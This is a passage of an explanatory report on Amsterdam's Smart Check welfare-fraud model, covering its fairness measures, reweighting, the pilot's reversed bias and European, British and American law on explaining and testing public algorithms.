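The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that were mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants.

The share of each group labelled worth investigating can also be calculated from the table. Dividing the share of a group that was wrongly flagged by its false positive rate gives the share labelled not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 gives 40 per cent, so about 60 per cent were labelled worth investigating. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 gives 53 per cent, so about 47 per cent were. Both figures are far above the 7 per cent that caseworkers normally flagged, so they don't describe Amsterdam's applicants in general. The 13-point gap could reflect a real difference in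 errors, harsher judgements of non-Dutch applicants, or both.

The city decided to equalise the last measure in the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also practical to calculate, because an office needs only the results of its investigations and the size of each group, not the truth about people it didn't investigate.

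But this measure can make a model look fairer to honest people than it is. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the city would have met its target. With the label rates above, the false positive rate would still be 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent for Dutch ones.

The test also showed that applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and that men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, but it was smaller overall.

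### How reweighting works

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which makes some files count more than others. Kamiran and Calders described the standard method, which gives a file from group g with label y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y).

The numerator is the share of files that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Suppose a welfare office has 500 old files on each of two groups, and investigators recorded fraud in 100 of group A's files and 200 of group B's.

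| | Files | Weight | Files × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, fraud | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Group A, no fraud | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |
| Group B, fraud | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Group B, no fraud | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |

For group B's fraud files, the weight is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75. During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each file by the file's weight. Both groups then have a weighted fraud rate of 30 per cent, so a feature that only reveals someone's group no longer helps predict the label. The office needs to know people's groups to calculate the weights, but not to use the finished model.

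Amsterdam's version gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one among applicants labeled investigation-worthy, and did the reverse among the rest. The standard formula would do the same if non-Western applicants were labeled investigation-worthy more often than Western ones.

However, *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software tool for correcting bias, says that the standard method, reweighting, focuses on statistical parity, and Amsterdam had chosen a different measure. *FairBalance* (2021) proposes different weights to equalise error rates. Each file's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of files in that group with the same label. In the example, the fraud files in each group would together count as much as the non-fraud files. Amsterdam could still reach its target with the standard weights, but it would need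 to run a test to find out.

Reweighting also removes the gap in the labels whether or not it reflects a real difference between the groups. If investigators caused the gap by judging group B more harshly, the weights cancel it on average, but each unfair verdict stays in the data. If group B really makes more errors, the weights will push the model towards underestimating the group's risk.

### The corrected model and the pilot

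The correction worked on the applications from the first test. The corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after the correction. The city didn't notice because it hadn't tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

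The correction also widened the gap in false discovery rates. The impossibility theorems rule out perfect results on every measure at once, but a model that is far from that limit can still improve on several together. This is a weaker result than Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The table uses the same label rates to compare Amsterdam's original model with an invented one that is more accurate for both groups.

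| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | Original model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 points | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 11 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 2 points |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4 points | 2 points |

The hypothetical model correctly flags 34 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 12, compared with 26 and 10 for Dutch applicants. The theorems can't establish whether Amsterdam could have built such a model, which is an empirical question.

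The city then tested the corrected model on real applicants. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time people could face a real investigation. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

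The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but it could not establish whether the model discriminated. Accounts also differ on whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The claim that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers is therefore less certain than the claim that it flagged too many people.

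### Why did the bias reverse?

Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that can't be the whole explanation. The corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often on the old applications but flagged women more often in the pilot, so something else must have changed between the two tests.

Amsterdam's new applicants may have differed from the people in the model's training data. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) cites research showing that a model's fairness can suffer even more than its accuracy when the population changes. *ABCinML* (2022) recalculates the weights for each new set of data, which might have helped Amsterdam, but the city would first have needed reliable labels for the new applicants.

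The threshold was probably too low as well. Suppose that half of the training files had the label, that 7 per cent of real applications deserved it, and that nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by the real odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93 gives about 0.096, or a real chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. A different threshold could also have changed the gaps between groups, since it would have flagged different people.

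The higher rate of wrong flags for women could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the numbers would be 293 women and 240 men, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

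The labels could also have caused some of the reversal, because a flag counts as wrong only if an investigator says so. For example, the model might flag 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, of whom 50 in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators clear all 50 of the Dutch applicants but only 40 of the others, Dutch applicants will seem 25 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers' own results had also shown more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. But investigators also judged the flags in the first test, where the pattern was the opposite, so their harshness could explain the reversal only if it had changed since then or combined with another cause.

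The published data can't show which cause mattered most. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent the reporters totals for each group. These totals don't show whether an investigator judged a particular applicant fairly. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, including its split of the data into training and test sets.

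### Other remedies

Repairing the labels has the strongest evidence when a better outcome is available to predict. Changing the American hospital algorithm's label cut its measured bias by 84 per cent. Amsterdam could have asked independent assessors to reread a sample of its 3,400 files, or replaced "investigation-worthy" with a more precise label, such as an overpayment above a fixed amount. Kamiran and Calders describe a method called "massaging", which changes some training labels to even out the groups. This adjusts the model rather than repairing the labels, because nobody checks whether the changed labels are true.

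An office can also train many models and, from those that are accurate enough, choose the one with the smallest gap. Researchers made both the model of American tax audits and Austria's employment model fairer with little or no loss of accuracy. The office would have to test its chosen model on new cases, since the best of 100 models on old data may have done well by chance.

Separate thresholds give an office more direct control than reweighting. Amsterdam could have raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants until the share wrongly flagged fell from 17.68 to 13.70 per cent, then adjusted the threshold as new results came in. But the office would need to know each applicant's nationality when it made the decision, and would treat two people with the same score differently because of their nationality. It would also set the thresholds at the wrong levels if investigators' verdicts were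 biased.

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from tests on past data, and Amsterdam's corrected model had also passed such a test. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence about how public-sector systems behave once they are part of an organisation's work. Any correction therefore needs a trial on current cases, preferably one in which a wrong flag has no consequences.

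De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake would then usually lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit. This seems a better use of an imperfect model, although it would have its own selection problem. People who have never applied aren't in the city's welfare files, so the city would have to look for them in other records, which may describe some groups poorly.

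Some critics want governments to withdraw these models. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling and for agencies to stop using such systems immediately. There is strikingly little evidence that the systems work, according to van Trigt's (2026) news report on the demand, *Amnesty International*. Rotterdam had already withdrawn its model. After the Dutch data protection authority raised concerns that the city was working on a new version, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) denied this in a letter to its council.

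### Should Amsterdam have continued?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city politician responsible for welfare, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, although he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

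The best argument for continuing with the model is that the bias remained after the city stopped using it. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that de Zwart's concerns about layered biases applied to caseworkers too. A model is also easier to test than a caseworker.

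A case at another Dutch agency supports the point about human bias. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 fraud files at the national benefits agency, the UWV. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44 per cent of those in the files but received 74 per cent of the fines. If nobody received more than one fine, they were about 3.6 times as likely to be fined as people with Dutch surnames. The figures don't show whether both groups had broken the rules equally often, and the agency never did the further research the analysis recommended. But staff also reported racist remarks in the fraud unit, and the agency's new chairman apologised for them.

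Bias in human decisions is a weaker argument for using a model that hasn't been shown to do better. Smart Check increased the number of investigations, and its main fairness result did not hold for new applicants, so it was reasonable for the city to stop using it on real people. The city could have kept testing it on past applications, as it had in 2022, without consequences for anyone, and used the same tests to look for bias among its caseworkers. The Participation Council's privacy objection would still have applied. City council member Elisabeth IJmker also wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to the people the city was trying to reach.

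Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center. In a 2024 letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has it. A second person reviews each benefit decision. Groot Wassink also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias affected whom the city investigated. He wrote that the city doesn't ask for or record applicants' religion or origin. This keeps the information from prejudiced caseworkers but also makes prejudice against people of a particular origin harder to measure.

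## What explanations and tests does the law require of public bodies?

A person who thinks a welfare office treated them worse because of their origin doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers social security and healthcare, a neutral-looking rule is indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the institution can't justify it. A claim has four steps:

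1. The claimant identifies a rule or practice and the protected group that it disadvantages.
2. The claimant presents facts from which a court can presume discrimination.
3. The burden of proof shifts, so the institution has to prove that it did not discriminate.
4. If the disadvantage is real, the institution has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

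| Step | What an explanation can supply | What a statistical test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | A feature that may be a proxy, such as a failed language test | How often the model flags each group |
| Presumption | Evidence that the feature raised this claimant's score | A gap too large to be chance |
| Shifted burden | Evidence that the model ignored the feature | Evidence that there is no gap |
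| Justification | Features the model might do without | Whether a model with a smaller gap finds as much fraud |

The invented welfare office in the first section flagged 100 of 1,000 claimants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. Those figures would probably be enough for a presumption of discrimination. The office could reply that 60 per cent of its flags were right in both groups. But suppose a model without the language columns found 280 of the same 300 frauds and flagged 300 people in group B instead of 400. The office would then struggle to show that the original model was necessary. A claimant could also dispute the 60 per cent figure, because it is based on the verdicts of the office's own investigators.

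Claimants rarely have such figures, and the law only partly makes up for this. In Danfoss (1989), employees could not understand their employer's pay system. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a gap between men's and women's average pay across a fairly large number of employees was enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to information about the person hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality* adds that when somebody alleges discrimination, the state should take all reasonable measures to find out whether it happened, including an independent investigation.

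The directive doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality, and the EU's main directive on age, disability and religion applies only to employment. A young person in Rotterdam who objected to the weight the city's model gave to age would have had to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The right to an explanation

Most people receive a decision letter at best. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless, for example, a law authorises them with safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Public bodies often say that a member of staff makes the final decision, as the Swedish, British and Austrian agencies did.

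The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened that reply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the companies using them made the decisions. The National Law Review reports that the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

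The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office whose staff follow nearly every flag. Records of how often staff depart from the score would be good evidence of whether it does. In Allegheny County, supervisors overrode the default often enough that it would be hard to argue that they simply followed the tool. The Austrian employment service won its case in 2025, after SCHUFA, because its advisers had full authority over the decision. It is less clear whether a flag that only starts an investigation has a "similarly significant" effect.

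The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people are entitled to know in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and its information suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite. A court in Vienna therefore suspected that the explanation was untrue. According to the judgment, the Vienna court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

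According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

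This is a fairly strong right for an individual. But of the items the expert listed, only the list of other people's scores might have shown a pattern, and under this ruling a judge may see it when the customer can't.

### Three court cases about public systems

Three well-known cases about public systems turned on secrecy or faulty rules, and none required a court to measure bias in a trained model.

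SyRI was a Dutch system that linked records from several public bodies to select people for fraud investigations. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life. The government said that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, but the court could not check this because the government had withheld the risk model and its indicators. The court noted that officials had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias. It found the safeguards too weak, but it did not find that SyRI discriminated.

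BOSCO is a Spanish computer program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. It applies fixed rules that officials took from the regulations. The transparency group Civio found that it was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government objected, citing intellectual property and security, but Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. Source code reveals more about a program like this than about France's trained benefits model, because a reader can compare each rule with the regulations.

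South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant also used fixed rules. Applicants had to have no income, and the state checked this automatically against bank accounts and government databases. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of an estimated target group of 18.3 million. The system could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative. In January 2025 the High Court declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

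Bank deposits are a poor measure of income, much as medical spending is a poor measure of illness. An institution can therefore rely on a poor measure without using machine learning, although the mistake is easier to find in a written rule than in a model.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. The European Commission's draft examples also include systems that flag benefit applications for a fraud check, even if a caseworker then takes over. But they exempt some tools that summarise medical reports or interviews, provided the caseworker checks the material. That exemption seems optimistic, given that one model's summaries of London care records played down women's needs more often than men's. The act also generally excludes software that only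 carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover BOSCO.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out duties on training data for high-risk systems, which address many of the problems in earlier sections. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, which should draw attention to labels such as "investigation-worthy". They must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens in a feedback loop. The data must also be sufficiently representative.

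The act doesn't specify how to carry out this examination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that this gives developers flexibility but leaves them unsure what counts as enough. A developer could carefully balance a dataset but barely examine its labels, where the more harmful bias may be.

Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, each body must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups face and its planned response if the harms occur. It must then report the results to a supervisory authority. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. This right applies even if a person made the decision using the system's output, so it covers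 cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may miss.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
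|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, in its wider form | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties on training data and rights assessments | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems, if their design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation was not postponed, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't rely on it before then. If the act covers the model that France's family benefits fund plans to keep fixed for several years, the fund may not have to meet these duties until 2030, although the GDPR and discrimination law already apply.

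### Using sensitive data to find bias

An office can't compare its errors for different ethnic groups unless it knows or can estimate who belongs to them. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health or religion, with some exceptions. The AI Act originally created another exception for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to the bodies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The European Union gave risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of why the extension was needed.

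To use sensitive data to correct bias, the office must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit and record access, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. No other party may have access, which protects the people the data describes but makes it harder for a university or newsroom to repeat the test. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

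The amendment also states that this permission does not oblige offices that use a system, rather than develop it, to look for bias. A city like Amsterdam, which doesn't record origin, could now find it easier to test for bias but could also decide not to.

Equality bodies may be able to learn more than individuals. Under the amended act, they can request the documents that a supervisory authority holds on a system, and the authority must ask the developer or public body for them where necessary. The documents could reveal a pattern across a whole group, but many of them won't exist until the high-risk duties apply.

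### Britain and the United States

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anybody brings a claim. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. By that standard, the Department for Work and Pensions' failure to analyse race and sex in its fairness test looks hard to defend.

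Britain also has a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The entries describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. A claimant can learn from the register that a model exists, but departments don't have to publish error rates for each group.

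In the United States, the federal government has moved away from testing for discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Federal regulations extended this ban to practices with a discriminatory effect, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases as little priority as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department removed the rules on discriminatory effects from its own Title VI regulations.

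People can still sue over deliberate discrimination, and employees can still bring disparate impact claims because Congress wrote those into a statute. Some states also protect users of public services. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender, and lets the people affected sue. California has similar rules for programmes that the state runs or funds. A claimant's chance of using a statistical test in court therefore depends heavily on where they live.

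### Do these duties cost too much or help fraudsters?

The EU acknowledged in its amendment that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. A small town may have no statistician, and assessments take staff time away from claims. Amsterdam spent over half a million euros on Smart Check and still abandoned it, though much of the money went on building the model. If an office lacks the money or staff to check whether its model wrongly flags one group more often, it has a good reason not to use the model for investigations.

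Agencies also worry that people will learn how to avoid detection, which is the reason the Dutch government gave for keeping SyRI's indicators secret. The concern is reasonable for features that people can easily misreport, such as who lives at an address. It is much weaker for age or a failed language test, which a claimant can't easily change. An office could disclose the sensitive details only to a court or supervisor and publish its error rates for each group, which would give a fraudster almost nothing to use. Random checks could still catch anyone who worked out the rules.

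### Can one person's explanation reveal a pattern?

Suppose the welfare office writes to a claimant, "We would not have selected you if you had passed the language test." This explanation could be accurate and might well satisfy the Court of Justice. Claimants in groups A and B could get the same letter. Both would learn from it about a suspicious feature, but neither could tell that the office flags group B four times as often.

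If all 500 flagged claimants shared their letters and said which group they belonged to, 400 of the letters would come from group B. Anyone who knew that each group made up half of the office's claimants could work out the gap. But people choose whether to share a letter. If members of group B were twice as likely to share theirs, two-thirds of the letters would come from group B even if the office flagged both groups equally. Letters from flagged people also can't be used to calculate the false positive rate, however many are shared.

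An explanation that meets the legal standard can help someone start a claim, but it can't reveal a pattern of bias on its own. To detect one, a court or equality body needs the agency's records on everyone it scored, and random checks of some people it didn't investigate. European law now gives agencies more freedom to run such a test, but it doesn't yet clearly require a welfare agency to publish the results.
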